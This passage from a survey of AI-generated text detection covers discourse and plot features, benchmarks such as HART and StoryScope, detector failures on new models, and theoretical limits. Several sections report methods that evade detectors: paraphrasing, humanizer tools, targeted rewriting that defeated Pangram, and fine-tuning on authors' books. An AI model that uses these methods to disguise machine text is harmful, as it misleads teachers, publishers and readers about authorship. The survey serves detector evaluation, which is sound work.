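|---|---|---|
| Recurring people and things | 0.826 | 0.728 |
| RST relations and motifs | 0.824 | 0.725 |
| Both of these | 0.884 | 0.775 |
| Wording and surface style | 0.930 | 0.852 |

Discourse relations reveal more about the source of the draft than about the source of the wording, as the hypothesis predicts. But the wording is a better guide to both than the relations are. Polishing probably leaves enough of a person's phrasing to show that a person wrote the draft, at least in HART. An investigator tracing a draft's origin should therefore not discard the wording in favour of the discourse tree.

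It is less clear how much the RST relations add to a full detector. Removing only the RST features from the version with one shared RoBERTa lowered its score from 81.1% to 76.4%, but removing every hand-built feature, including RST, lowered it less, to 79.9%.

### New genres

All these scores come from genres in the training data. Both groups also trained on three of HART's genres and tested on the fourth. The table gives the average TPR at 1% FPR:

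| Unseen genre | RACE | Longformer with motifs | CoCo | D2C-Routing | RoBERTa, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv papers | 76.3% | 58.6% | 55.9% | 67.6% | 74.6% |
| Student essays | 59.7% | 47.9% | 28.7% | 36.6% | 30.9% |
| News | 44.3% | 35.4% | 39.4% | 38.5% | 43.6% |
| Creative writing | 30.8% | 31.6% | 30.9% | 30.6% | 30.9% |

The first three columns are from Li and colleagues and the last two from Chen and colleagues, who used their own training setup, so small differences between the two sets of columns mean little. On arXiv papers, RACE scores only seven points lower than on familiar genres, but plain RoBERTa does nearly as well. On creative writing, every detector recognises less than a third of the texts. RACE has a large lead over plain RoBERTa only on student essays, and nobody has repeated that comparison on a single setup.

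D2C-Routing did worse still on MixSet, another collection of texts with mixed authorship. Without further training, it had a macro-F1 of 0.23 and a below-chance AUROC of 0.44. Detection also depends on text length. On HART, the average TPR was 69.3% for the shortest quarter of the texts and 89.3% for the longest.

### Which relations mark a machine?

One reason for the losses on new genres may be that no fixed set of relations marks machine text. Four comparisons give different lists:

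| Study | Texts | More common in human text | More common in machine text |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Under the Surface* (2024) | Yelp reviews | Temporal, Evaluation | Background |
| Kim and colleagues | Reviews and stories | Temporal | Background |
| Kim and colleagues | Long stories with passages by GPT-4 | | Temporal, Elaboration |
| Li and colleagues | HART's four genres | Attribution, Temporal | Elaboration, Cause |

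Elaboration relations are a more consistent sign of machine text than Temporal relations, though parsers assign the Elaboration label too often. In long stories, Temporal relations may point to the opposite source, because the label covers different kinds of storytelling. According to *StoryScope* (2026), human stories contain more flashbacks, while AI stories tend to have tidy, single-track plots. But a plot told strictly in order can also produce many Temporal relations, one for every "then" and "after that", so counting them would not separate human stories from AI ones.

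The difference in attribution (linking a statement to its source) may reflect how the researchers made the machine texts. A reporter has interviews and documents to cite, but HART's models received only a headline. A model given the reporter's notes might attribute as many statements as the reporter did. A user who supplies real quotations would then remove this difference without trying to disguise the text.

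### Who edited the humanized texts?

Humanized texts were the hardest class for D2C-Routing. Its single models recognised the machine draft in 94.8% of them but human wording in only 64.4%. This may be because most of the humanized texts in HART never had a human editor.

Bao and colleagues humanized their machine texts by prompting LLMs to vary the language or imitate a human text, using three commercial humanizers, and paying five people to edit 50 texts each. *Triospect* (Bao, Rong and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on a closely related benchmark, reports 250 texts edited by people and 765 by the commercial tools. The total of 1,015 is exactly the size of the humanized class in both RACE and D2C-Routing, so about three quarters of the texts with supposedly human wording came straight from a program.

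The other 2,985 humanized texts, which LLMs had rewritten from prompts, make up 43% of the machine-generated class. A machine draft that an LLM rewrote to sound human therefore counts as "machine-generated", while one that a commercial humanizer rewrote counts as "humanized". The commercial tools probably use language models too, so the boundary between the two classes partly reflects which product someone used.

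This boundary does not matter for a policy that forbids all machine drafts. When Chen and colleagues merged the classes to test only whether a machine had drafted the text, their rerun of RACE reached an AUROC of 0.994 and caught 97.3% of machine drafts at a 5% false positive rate. Their own combined system caught 98.5%. These results are much better than the four-class averages suggest, but they apply only to familiar genres and a fairly lenient threshold.

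There is less evidence about human editing. The five editors had to change more than half of each text, dividing their edits equally between words, sentences and paragraphs. *DETree* (2025), another detection study that uses HART, suggests that human editing does not fundamentally change the original text's characteristics. Bao and colleagues likewise found that Fast-DetectGPT identified the human-edited texts with high accuracy but often failed on those from the commercial tools.

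But the editors were told to improve the language and preserve the meaning, and nobody asked them to avoid detection. If the random split was even, only about 50 of their texts were in the RACE test set. None of these experiments included a student who reorders a machine draft's argument, cuts half the points and adds others, which is the kind of editing most likely to change the relations between clauses.

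## Comparing plots and outlines with the help of a language model

RST parsers are least reliable at the top of the tree, where the outline of a long text would appear. Another approach skips the tree and has an LLM read the whole text and answer questions about it. Russell and colleagues did this for fiction in *StoryScope* (April 2026) to test whether a classifier can detect a machine author from the way a story is told, without considering the prose. Jenna Russell, who is also an intern at the AI-detection company Pangram, told 404 Media for *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad* that she hopes eventually to "separate human ideas from AI-generated ideas".

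### From stories to 304 questions

The human stories came from Books3, a large collection of pirated e-books. An LLM turned each of 10,272 published short stories into a prompt of at most 120 words, and five models wrote a new story from each prompt: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. With 24 machine stories missing, the total was 61,608. The method then has five steps:

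1. An LLM turns a story into a structured summary. It lists the characters and their motives, the events and their causes, the flashbacks, and what the story hides from the reader.
2. Another LLM compares the six summaries for the same prompt, without knowing who wrote which story, and proposes features on which they differ. Russell and colleagues did this for 100 prompts and got 408 features.
3. A program merges near-duplicates. This left 304 closed questions in ten groups, such as plot, perspective and temporal structure.
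4. Gemini 3 Flash reads each full story and answers the questions one group at a time. When it had to answer all of them at once, it skipped nearly a third.
5. Boosted trees, which many stylometric classifiers also use, predict the author from the answers.

The summaries in the first step affected which features the method found. When the LLM compared the raw stories instead, it proposed more questions about vocabulary, humour and imagery, and only six of the 20 most useful features were the same.

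Here are three of the questions, with answers for an invented story about an engineer who returns to a bridge she once built:

| Question | Possible answers | Answer | Numbers for the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the narrator comment on the themes, beyond what the characters think? | No, yes | Yes | 0, 1 |
| How directly do subplots echo the central theme? | No subplots, parallel, contrasting, independent | No subplots | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
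| How continuous is the chain of causes from the first incident to the ending? | 1 to 5 | 4 | 4 |

The answers to the subplot question have no natural order, so each one gets its own column. Answering the questions for the whole collection cost about $1,600, or less than three cents per story.

### How well the answers identify the author

Russell and colleagues tested the classifier on 1,384 prompts not used in its training. The table shows macro-F1 scores. Labelling every story as AI would score about 45% on the first task, and guessing among the six sources would score about 17% on the second.

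| Questions used | Human or AI | Which of six sources |
|---|---|---|
| 30 core narrative questions | 84.8% | 46.5% |
| 39 style questions | 85.8% | 60.4% |
| 257 narrative questions | 93.2% | 68.4% |
| All 304 questions | 96.0% | 77.3% |

The narrative set leaves out 47 questions whose answers depend heavily on style. When the narrative classifier misidentified a source, it mostly confused one AI model with another, especially Gemini with DeepSeek.

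The classifier scored 93.2%, but the published scores imply that it labelled about 11% of the human stories as machine-written and missed about 2% of the machine-written ones. A publisher who used it to reject submissions would turn away about one in nine human authors.

Some of the largest differences between the two groups were:

| Feature | AI stories | Human stories |
|---|---|---|
| Emotions appear mainly as bodily sensations | 81% | 38% |
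| Narrator states the theme | 77% | 52% |
| No subplots | 79% | 57% |
| Protagonist's choice brings about the resolution | 69% | 46% |
| Protagonist's choices are morally mixed | 38% | 59% |
| Story names specific other works | 24% | 47% |

Each answer is weak evidence by itself. If a story is equally likely to have been written by a human or an AI, learning that its narrator states the theme raises the probability that an AI wrote it to only 60%. The classifier needs many answers, and these overlap a great deal. Removing any one group from the narrative set lowered the score by at most 1.2 points.

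The largest difference in the table also concerns wording more than plot. An author chooses sentence by sentence whether to write "she was afraid" or describe a tightening chest, and an editor could change that without changing the story. The questions about characters, which include this one, scored 80.2% on their own. The questions about temporal structure, such as flashbacks and jumps in time, are the furthest from wording and were the least informative group. They scored only 62.0%, not far above the 55.9% that a classifier reached from word counts alone.

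### Length, memory and labelling errors

The human stories in the test averaged 6,418 words and the AI stories 4,523, partly because three of the models wrote far less than the prompts asked for. Russell and colleagues therefore selected human and AI stories of matching length, and the narrative score was again 93.2%.

A model might also have memorised a famous story and reproduced it. The researchers looked for long word sequences that an AI story shared with the original and flagged 0.7% of the stories, mostly versions of classics such as *Heart of Darkness*. The score barely changed when they dropped every prompt with a flagged story.

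The labels depend on how accurately Gemini answers the questions. Over five repeated runs, agreement among its answers was 0.90 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two people also answered 240 of the questions about 12 stories. On a similar scale, their agreement with Gemini averaged 0.84, and their agreement with each other was 0.74. This level of agreement is good for questions of this kind, but 12 stories are a small sample for 304 questions.

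Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), who reused the data for *CraftAlign*, note that the split into training and test sets keeps all versions of a story together but not all stories by the same author. The classifier may therefore have trained on other stories by some of the authors in the test set.

### Borrowed prompts and published authors

Each human story shares a prompt with five AI stories, but the human authors never saw these prompts. An LLM wrote the prompts and was instructed to convey each story's "essence / theme / style". One prompt, about a bone expert who joins a police investigation, says that the work will change her "perspective on the living and the dead". Prompts like this may lead a model to state the theme or end the story with a change of heart. This may explain part of the difference in stated themes, and may also help explain why 47% of AI stories resolve through inner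 understanding or acceptance, compared with 27% of human ones.

*Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (Sedaghat Payam, 2026) analyzes the same data but leaves out the human stories because of where the prompts came from. Stories that different models wrote from the same prompt were 41% closer in their narrative features than stories they wrote from different but similar prompts. The figure fell to 25% when the comparison used only prompts with a very close match. Measurements of how much AI plots resemble one another therefore depend heavily on the prompts.

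The choice of human authors matters too. The human authors in the test include Stephen King and Joyce Carol Oates, according to 404 Media, and many of the stories had already been selected for popular anthologies. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo models the beginnings of human stories and compared the models' continuations with the real ones. The difference was largest for stories from *The New Yorker* and smaller for stories from a self-publishing website and from writing workshops. The study measured how much theme, emotion and style vary within and between stories, rather than plot. But if the plots of amateur stories are also closer to machine writing, a classifier trained on published fiction will wrongly flag more amateurs than the test suggests.

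### Matching outlines through questions

StoryScope's fixed questions about protagonists and subplots do not suit an obituary or a blog post. *QUDSIM* (Namuduri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead generates new questions for each text. It draws on a linguistic theory that treats a text as a series of answers to unspoken questions, known as questions under discussion (QUDs). Two texts have a similar outline if their passages answer the same questions, even if the answers differ.

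GPT-4o first cuts each text into passages on a single topic, removes names and other details, and writes one or two general questions that each passage answers. It then searches the other text for sentences that answer those questions. For a passage A in one text and a passage B in the other, the score is:

score from A to B = average over A's questions of (answering sentences in B ÷ answering sentences in B's whole text)

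QUDsim = 2 × (A to B) × (B to A) ÷ ((A to B) + (B to A))

The second line is the harmonic mean of the scores in the two directions. The passages match if both scores are above a threshold, which Namuduri and colleagues set at 0.20.

In one of their examples, the head of NASA has to tell the incoming president why it is a secret that the Earth is flat. In a variant, the secret is that the Earth is the centre of the solar system. Suppose that passage A, from the flat-Earth story, gives the question "Why has the secret been kept?" Four sentences in the other story answer it, and three of them are in passage B, so the score from A to B is 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75. Passage B gives two questions. All the sentences that answer the first are in passage A, but only one of four that answer the second, so the score from B to A is (1 + 0.25) ÷ 2 = 0.625. QUDsim is then 0.68, and the passages match. (These counts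 are invented.)

Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote nearly the same story for both prompts. In each, a nervous official reveals the secret in a tense conversation, justifies keeping it by warning of panic and social collapse, and leaves the president-elect with the burden. GPT-4o's flat-Earth story follows a similar outline. A Reddit user who answered the flat-Earth prompt wrote instead about a practical joke that NASA's leaders play on each new president.

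To measure this more widely, Namuduri and colleagues counted how often two consecutive passages in one text matched two consecutive passages in another. Texts by two different models shared an average of 0.8 to 1.2 such sequences, compared with 0.3 to 0.9 for texts by a model and a person. Matching sequences of three passages were rarer, at 0.27 for every pair of models and at most 0.10 for a model and a person.

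The evidence is thin, however. There were only ten human texts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's texts shared slightly more two-passage sequences with them than with Gemini's. The human texts were also more than twice as long as the models', which Namuduri and colleagues acknowledge may account for some of the difference.

Individual matches are unreliable too. QUDsim had an F1 of 0.38 when compared with matches that linguistics students had found. Two other methods scored lower: comparing the passages' meanings with embeddings, which represent text as lists of numbers (0.29), and simply asking GPT-4o-mini how similar the passages were (0.36). The students also often disagreed with each other. When two of them looked for the passages that answered a question, their choices overlapped by 56% on average.

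Newer and larger experiments support the main finding. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) compared human and model stories written from the same 44 prompts, which came from a Reddit creative writing forum. Annotators read one story and chose which of two others had the more similar narrative. When the first story came from a model and the other two came from a person and a different model, they chose the model's story 91% of the time. An automated version with over 50,000 comparisons and ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, showed the same pattern. Showing the models all the earlier stories and asking for one as different as possible changed little. *Echoes in AI* (2025) reports that plot elements in LLM stories recur across outputs and models, while those in human stories rarely do.

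A teacher could use this repetition by having several models answer an assignment and comparing the outlines of their answers with that of a student's essay. Namuduri and colleagues did not test this use. It risks casting suspicion on honest students, because their outlines will match the models' when the assignment prescribes the structure.

### Is structure harder to disguise than style?

On unedited stories, analyzing the plot takes more work than measuring style and gives less accurate results. Russell and colleagues also trained boosted trees on 144 ordinary stylometric features, such as sentence lengths and function words. On the harder task of identifying which of six sources a story came from, these scored 99.6%, compared with 68.4% for the narrative questions. A fine-tuned language model scored 99.8%. Structure is therefore worth using only if it remains informative after changes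 that remove the stylistic evidence.

Russell and colleagues had Gemini find and rewrite seven kinds of typical AI phrasing, including clichés and overwrought prose, in 278 of its own stories, using examples from professional writers as a guide. The narrative classifier scored 93.9% on the edited stories and 95.5% on the originals. The researchers conclude that narrative features are "a more durable basis for authorship analysis" because a writer would have to restructure the story to change them.

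The result shows that the classifier does not depend on those phrases. But the edits replaced only short stretches of text and left the plot alone, so the plot features should have changed little. The researchers also do not report how the stylometric classifier did on the edited stories. It was so far ahead on the unedited ones that it might still have done better. Przystalski and colleagues' stylometric classifier still caught nearly all machine texts after automatic paraphrasing.

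*GENIE* (2026), a follow-up to QUDsim by some of the same researchers, compares the content of many stories written from one prompt. It asks the same questions about each story and scores how unusual the answers are. The scores changed when the researchers altered a feature such as the plot or setting, but not significantly when they only paraphrased the text. A detector based on such scores would therefore be harder to evade by rewriting sentences than by rewriting the story.

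Yang and colleagues tested that second case by having three LLMs revise 50 AI stories in full, while keeping the premise, main characters and major events. When the LLMs were asked generally for a more human story, a classifier built on StoryScope's 304 features labeled an average of 19% of the revisions as human. This rose to 47% when the instructions targeted specific features of each story. Restructuring a story is therefore not much of an obstacle, since a program can plan and carry out the changes, though the classifier still labeled just over half of the stories as machine-written even with targeted instructions.

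The 47% may overestimate how often such a revision would fool a different detector, because the same classifier chose the instructions and scored the results. The classifier also uses stylistic features, so changes to the prose may account for some of the effect. Eight human reviewers gave a more independent judgment. They saw five versions of each of 20 stories and picked the two that seemed most human. They picked the human original 73.8% of the time, the story with targeted revisions 45.6% and the unrevised AI story 24.4%. Neither study tested models fine-tuned on an author's books, which might produce different plots from the start.

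## Testing a detector on rewritten text, new subjects and newer models

Most high scores in detection research come from texts that resemble the detector's training data. Anyone who plans to rely on a detector needs to know how it does when the texts differ, and six tests cover the main differences:

| Test | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| New genre | For example, essays and reviews | News |
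| New generating model | Models available when the developer built the detector | A model released later |
| Paraphrase | Unedited machine text | Machine text that a program has reworded |
| Humanizing | Unedited machine text | Machine text that a program has rewritten to seem human |
| Fine-tuned generator | Output of ordinary chat models | Output of a model trained further on particular authors |
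| New language | English | For example, Czech or Chinese |

Each test needs new human texts as well as new machine texts. In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) trained a classifier based on DeBERTa, a relative of RoBERTa, on the question-and-answer collection HC3 and tested it on a second collection of answers. It flagged every machine answer, but it also rated the human answers 85% likely to be machine-written on average, and its AUROC was only 0.53. About 70% of HC3 comes from the same Reddit forum as the second collection, so new subject matter can hardly explain the failure. Differences in how the researchers prepared the two collections may be responsible.

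Competitions vary in how many of these tests they include. The near-perfect top scores in the Counter Turing Test were for test texts from the same collection as the training texts. Roy and colleagues list robustness to disguised text and new domains as future work. The 2025 PAN competition included unfamiliar models and disguised texts, and its best entry still made few mistakes. *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026) again lists robustness and more domains and languages as future goals.

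### New genres

El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection*, measured 284 features of grammar, vocabulary, emotion and meaning in texts from ten genres and 30 models. They used an updated version of MAGE, the collection that Kim and colleagues knew as DeepfakeTextDetect. Their classifier was a linear support vector machine, which adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. The table shows its average macro-F1 when the training data included the genre or model family in the test, and when it did not:

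| What changes | Included in training | Left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Genre | 0.903 | 0.800 |
| Model family | 0.741 | 0.624 |
| Both | 0.787 | 0.602 |

The drop in performance varied widely around the averages. Leaving scientific writing out of the training data caused no drop on that genre, but leaving out a collection of very short stories caused a drop of 23 points. For the EleutherAI model family, the drop was 35 points. In the hardest condition, with both the genre and the model family left out of training, the AUROC was still 0.951. The classifiers therefore ranked most texts correctly, and much of the loss probably came from a threshold that no longer suited the scores.

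El Attar and colleagues also trained a single classifier on all ten genres and tested it on four others, with machine texts by GPT-4 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Its macro-F1 was 0.811, slightly below the 0.832 it reached on familiar texts, while Longformer's fell from 0.907 to 0.703. Hand-built features can therefore carry over to new material better than a neural classifier that is more accurate on familiar texts.

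But grammar contributed little to this result. Removing the part-of-speech features lowered the score by about one point, and removing the features that describe word forms, such as tense and number, raised it to 0.840. Removing three measures of vocabulary richness lowered the score to 0.575, and a classifier with only those three scored 0.894. This is some evidence against the idea that features further from word choice carry over better. However, some richness measures depend on text length, and most of the 30 models are old, so the advantage of these measures may be smaller on other texts and newer models.

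*StyleDecipher* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2025) reports that its style-based detector beat others by up to 36.30% on unfamiliar genres. The typical gain may be much smaller.

### Newer models

A detector can do well on text from one model and fail on text from another model of the same period. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) cites an evaluation in which Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.55 on text by Claude and at least 0.88 on text by several other models. Some comparisons find newer models harder to detect. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) reports lower scores on GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and other recent models than on older ones. In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026), which used LLMs as detectors, the average F1 was 74% on text by Llama 3.3 and 64% on text by Claude Opus 4.7.

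In *LLMTrace* (2025), one detector's F1 score was higher on newer models, rising by about 0.11 per year of release date. The paper attributes this to the training data, which covered recent commercial models well and small older ones poorly, so a model's age is not itself the cause.

*Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) measured how detectors perform as new language model versions appear. The researchers had 23 model versions rewrite 4,000 abstracts that the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published between 2009 and 2018, well before ChatGPT. The versions came from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba and dated from June 2023 to August 2026. The researchers then fine-tuned RoBERTa classifiers on rewrites by different sets of versions and set each classifier's threshold to flag 1% of human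 abstracts.

| Versions in the training data | Share of rewrites caught |
|---|---|
| The version in the test | 99.9% (median of 23) |
| That version and all earlier ones from the same company | 99.3% (median of 23) |
| Earlier ones only, 18 of the 20 possible tests | 95.4% (median; lowest 85.5%) |
| Earlier ones only, tested on GPT-5 | 26.6% |
| Earlier ones only, tested on Meta's Muse-Glimmer | 3.8% |

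These detectors kept working through most model releases but failed abruptly at two. A classifier trained only on GPT-4 caught at most 0.6% of the rewrites by any version from GPT-5 onwards, while one trained only on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 still caught 86% of those by Qwen3.8. A yearly review would therefore be a poor safeguard, since a detector can pass it and then fail when a new model is released a week later.

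Classifiers trained on text from newer models can also miss text from older ones. Those trained on the three GPT-5.6 versions caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. Yet a classifier trained on a late version of GPT-4o caught 99.5% of the rewrites by Llama 3.3, a model from another company but the same period. A developer who replaces old training examples with new ones may therefore end up with a detector that misses older machine-generated text, which is still in circulation.

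To find out why, Nakajima and Mizuno compared how often each version used each word. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of word frequencies are identical and 1 when they have no words in common:

divergence = ½ × KL(P, M) + ½ × KL(Q, M)

P and Q are the two versions' word frequencies, and M is their average. KL(P, M) is the logarithm of how many times more frequent a word is in P than in M, averaged over the words in P. A detector trained on one version was worse at recognising another the more the two diverged, with a correlation of −0.85. GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer diverged most from their nearest predecessors. An institution could calculate the divergence using a sample of a new model's output, and retest its detector if the result is high.

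A simple detector based on word frequencies failed at the same releases. The study did not test a detector based on grammar or discourse, so it does not show whether one would have done better.

### Habits that models lose

The best-known example of a habit that language models have lost is the word "delve", which early ChatGPT versions overused. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) estimates that a set of such words was 3.5 times as common in LLM-assisted papers as in others in early 2023, but only 1.5 times as common by 2026. "Delve" declined after mid-2024, while "underscore" kept rising. In papers from a conference on human–computer interaction, *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) found a similar peak in 2024, followed by a decline.

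Authors may have deleted these words once they became notorious, or the models may have stopped producing them. Two papers give direct evidence for the second explanation. *Beyond Via* (2026) found that newer LLMs have largely abandoned "delve" and "intricate". In *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 used the marker words typical of 2026 at least as often as real abstracts from that year did, but used few of those that had peaked earlier. A word list from 2024 would therefore miss some LLM use in 2026, even if nobody tried to hide it.

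Grammar also changes between model generations. *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) compared health misinformation written by models from 2024 and 2026. A model's generation was a better predictor of its style than the company that made it. The 2024 models wrote formally, with many nominalisations, while the 2026 models wrote more directly and argumentatively. Reinhart and colleagues had found that GPT-4o used nominalisations, among other forms, about twice as often as people. A classifier that gives nominalisations a large weight may therefore be losing one of its best cues.

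### Keeping a detector up to date

Retraining on every version seems the obvious remedy, but Nakajima and Mizuno found that it has a cost. They tried two ways of covering all 23 versions, and also tested Pangram, a commercial detector that some conferences and journals use:

| Screen | Human abstracts flagged | Muse-Glimmer rewrites missed |
|---|---|---|
| 23 separate detectors, any of which can flag a text | 11.9% | 1.4% |
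| One detector trained on all 23 versions | 0.8% | 33.8% |
| Pangram 3.3.2 | 0.02% | 79.8% |

Each of the 23 detectors wrongly flags about 1% of human abstracts. If their mistakes were independent, together they would flag 1 − 0.99²³, or about 21%. The real figure is lower because they often flag the same abstracts, but together they still wrongly flag one in eight human authors. Raising the thresholds so that the whole group flags about 1% of human abstracts makes it miss a sixth of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

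Pangram's miss rate ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer, with no significant relation to the models' release dates. It also varied by discipline, from 26.5% in the social sciences to 45.2% in the health sciences. Pangram retired this version at the end of September 2026, so its current product may do better or worse.

In *Hitting a Moving Target*, Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) tested Pangram on scientific abstracts they had GPT 5.4 write. When OpenAI released the model in March 2026, Pangram recognised AI involvement in only 34% of the abstracts, but it did much better after an update in May. Its developer had reported that it caught 99.5% of GPT 5.4's text at the time of release. The researchers suggest that text length or their unusual prompt and data could explain the disagreement. Customers can't tell which figure applies to their own texts without testing some.

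Human writing changes too, and new human training data is hard to find because nobody can be sure that an internet text written after 2022 is human. Ren and colleagues simulated this problem using abstracts from before ChatGPT. They trained a detector on abstracts from 2010 and tested it on later ones. It correctly recognised 85.9% of human sentences from 2010 but only 73.4% from 2020. As a detector ages, it can therefore mislabel more human writing as machine-generated, as well as miss more machine text.

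### Paraphrased and humanized text

In 2023, paraphrasing defeated most available detectors. Krishna and colleagues built DIPPER, the paraphraser later used in the DTransformer experiments, and its output evaded GPTZero, DetectGPT and OpenAI's classifier. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) tested repeated paraphrasing on news passages of about 300 tokens. DetectGPT's AUROC fell from 0.965 to 0.252, so it usually rated the paraphrased machine text as more human than the human text. At 1% FPR, the share of machine texts that OpenAI's larger RoBERTa detector caught fell from 100% to 60%. Krishna and colleagues had proposed that AI companies store their models' output and search it for matches, but repeated paraphrasing reduced the accuracy of that method from 100% to below 60%.

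Later benchmarks, such as RAID (2024), collected many kinds of disguised text and exposed similar weaknesses. Ren and colleagues write that modern supervised detectors generally "saturate such benchmarks", so a high score on RAID no longer shows that a detector is better than other recent ones.

The effect of rewriting also depends on the detector. Baidya and colleagues had a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters rewrite 200 ChatGPT answers lightly and then more heavily, and tested five fine-tuned classifiers. After heavy rewriting, RoBERTa's AUROC fell from 0.990 to 0.962 and DistilBERT's from 0.990 to 0.857. The share of answers that DistilBERT caught fell from 99.5% to 67.5%. The researchers conclude that light rewriting never makes detection harder, but in their results it lowered DistilBERT's AUROC to 0.951. This was also a mild test, because the rewriting model was so small.

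The losses are larger when someone rewrites text to defeat a particular detector. When Ren and colleagues did this with Pangram, the share of machine-generated abstracts it caught fell from 96% to 27%. Good results on a fixed set of paraphrases are therefore weak evidence that a detector will catch text from someone who can test each version on it. There is no sign yet that discourse features solve this problem, since even ordinary paraphrasing removed most of the advantage of Kim and colleagues' motifs.

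Ren and colleagues propose a detector that adapts to the texts it receives. It starts with texts known to be human-written and a batch of new, unlabelled ones, then trains a classifier to accept all the known human texts while flagging as much of the batch as possible. Human texts in the batch should pass because they resemble the known ones, whereas rewritten machine texts share patterns that distinguish them from human texts.

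After three rounds of rewriting and retraining, this method caught 99% of machine-written sentences, compared with 49% for an ordinary classifier. But the published accuracies imply that both also flagged about 10% of human sentences. The method needs a batch containing enough similar machine text, so a teacher with one suspicious essay could not use it.

### Models fine-tuned on an author's works

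Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, report a loss about as large as the one on Muse-Glimmer. They asked three LLMs and graduates of creative writing programmes to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. They then fine-tuned ChatGPT separately on each of 30 authors' complete works and had it write passages in that author's style.

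| Detector | Flagged when prompted | Flagged after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 97% | 3% |
| GPTZero | 91% | 0% |

At the threshold Chakrabarty and colleagues used, neither detector flagged any of the human passages. The fine-tuned passages were also better imitations than the prompted ones. Readers with creative writing degrees strongly preferred the human passages to the prompted ones, but preferred the fine-tuned passages to the human ones for both style and quality. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that clichés partly explained why these readers disliked text that the detector recognised, and that the fine-tuned models largely stopped producing clichés.

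Both detectors are commercial classifiers, and the comparison did not include one that uses discourse or plot. It would have tested such a detector poorly, because a 450-word passage has little room for structure and the detailed prompts gave people and models less freedom to differ in what they told. The experiment also can't show whether fine-tuning on whole novels changes how a model plots a long story or mainly changes its prose.

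### Other languages

A detector that works in English may need rebuilding for another language. El Attar and colleagues warn that measures of vocabulary richness depend on the language. This is to be expected, because in some languages a single word can take many endings. Discourse features also depend on a parser, and parsers make many more mistakes in languages such as German than in English.

Retraining on the new language can help a great deal. *C-ReD* (2026), a Chinese benchmark with texts by nine models, reports average AUROCs of 0.65 and 0.997 for RoBERTa on film reviews, presumably from before and after training on the benchmark's own texts. But high scores after retraining may again depend on test data that resembles the training data, and the developer has to repeat the other five tests in the new language.

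### A limit on every detector

Poor results on new models could mean that detectors need better training data, or that human and machine writing have become too similar for any detector to separate. Sadasivan and colleagues described the second possibility mathematically, using the total variation distance (TV):

TV = ½ × sum over all possible texts of |probability that a machine writes the text − probability that a person does|

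TV is 0 if people and machines produce every text with the same probability, and 1 if they never produce the same text. At any threshold, a detector's true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. Adding up the best possible rates over all thresholds gives a limit on the AUROC:

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

For TV = 0.2, this is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. For TV = 0.5, it is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875. The limits are stricter for anyone who needs a low rate of false accusations:

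| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 90% |

The theorem holds for any detector, including one that uses discourse structure, but it does not imply that detection will get harder. Sadasivan and colleagues reach that conclusion by assuming that more advanced models produce text closer to human writing. They support this assumption with evidence from a small artificial language and from four sizes of GPT-2, where the estimated distance from human web text shrank as the models grew. They acknowledge that the true distance is extremely hard to estimate for real text.

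Evidence from later models does not clearly support the assumption. Gude and colleagues conclude that larger and newer models are no closer to human writing in professional news, and that their sentences have become easier for a parser to analyse. Nakajima and Mizuno's results allow a more direct estimate of TV. A detector can catch 99.9% of rewrites at 1% FPR only if TV is at least 0.999 − 0.01, or about 0.99. Even for Muse-Glimmer, a classifier trained on its rewrites caught 97.4%, which requires a TV of at least 0.96. The older detectors' drop to 3.8% therefore came from what they had learned, not from the theoretical limit.

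These estimates apply to whole abstracts rewritten with a standard prompt. The distance could be much smaller for a model trained to imitate particular people, a case that Sadasivan and colleagues explicitly include. The 3% catch rate for fine-tuned ChatGPT doesn't show that the distance is small, because a detector trained on such passages might recognise them.

### More text from the same source

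Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the theorem but dispute the pessimistic conclusion. If an investigator has several texts from one source, the relevant distance is between whole collections, and it approaches 1 as the collections grow.

Take the earlier example of a template that occurs in 60% of a model's texts and 50% of human ones. For a detector that checks only whether the template is present, TV is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, so its AUROC on single texts can't exceed 0.595. In fact it is 0.55. Counting the template over several independent texts gives approximately:

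| Texts from one source | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | above 0.999 |

Chakraborty and colleagues show that the number of texts needed grows in proportion to:

(1 ÷ TV²) × log(1 ÷ (1 − target AUROC))

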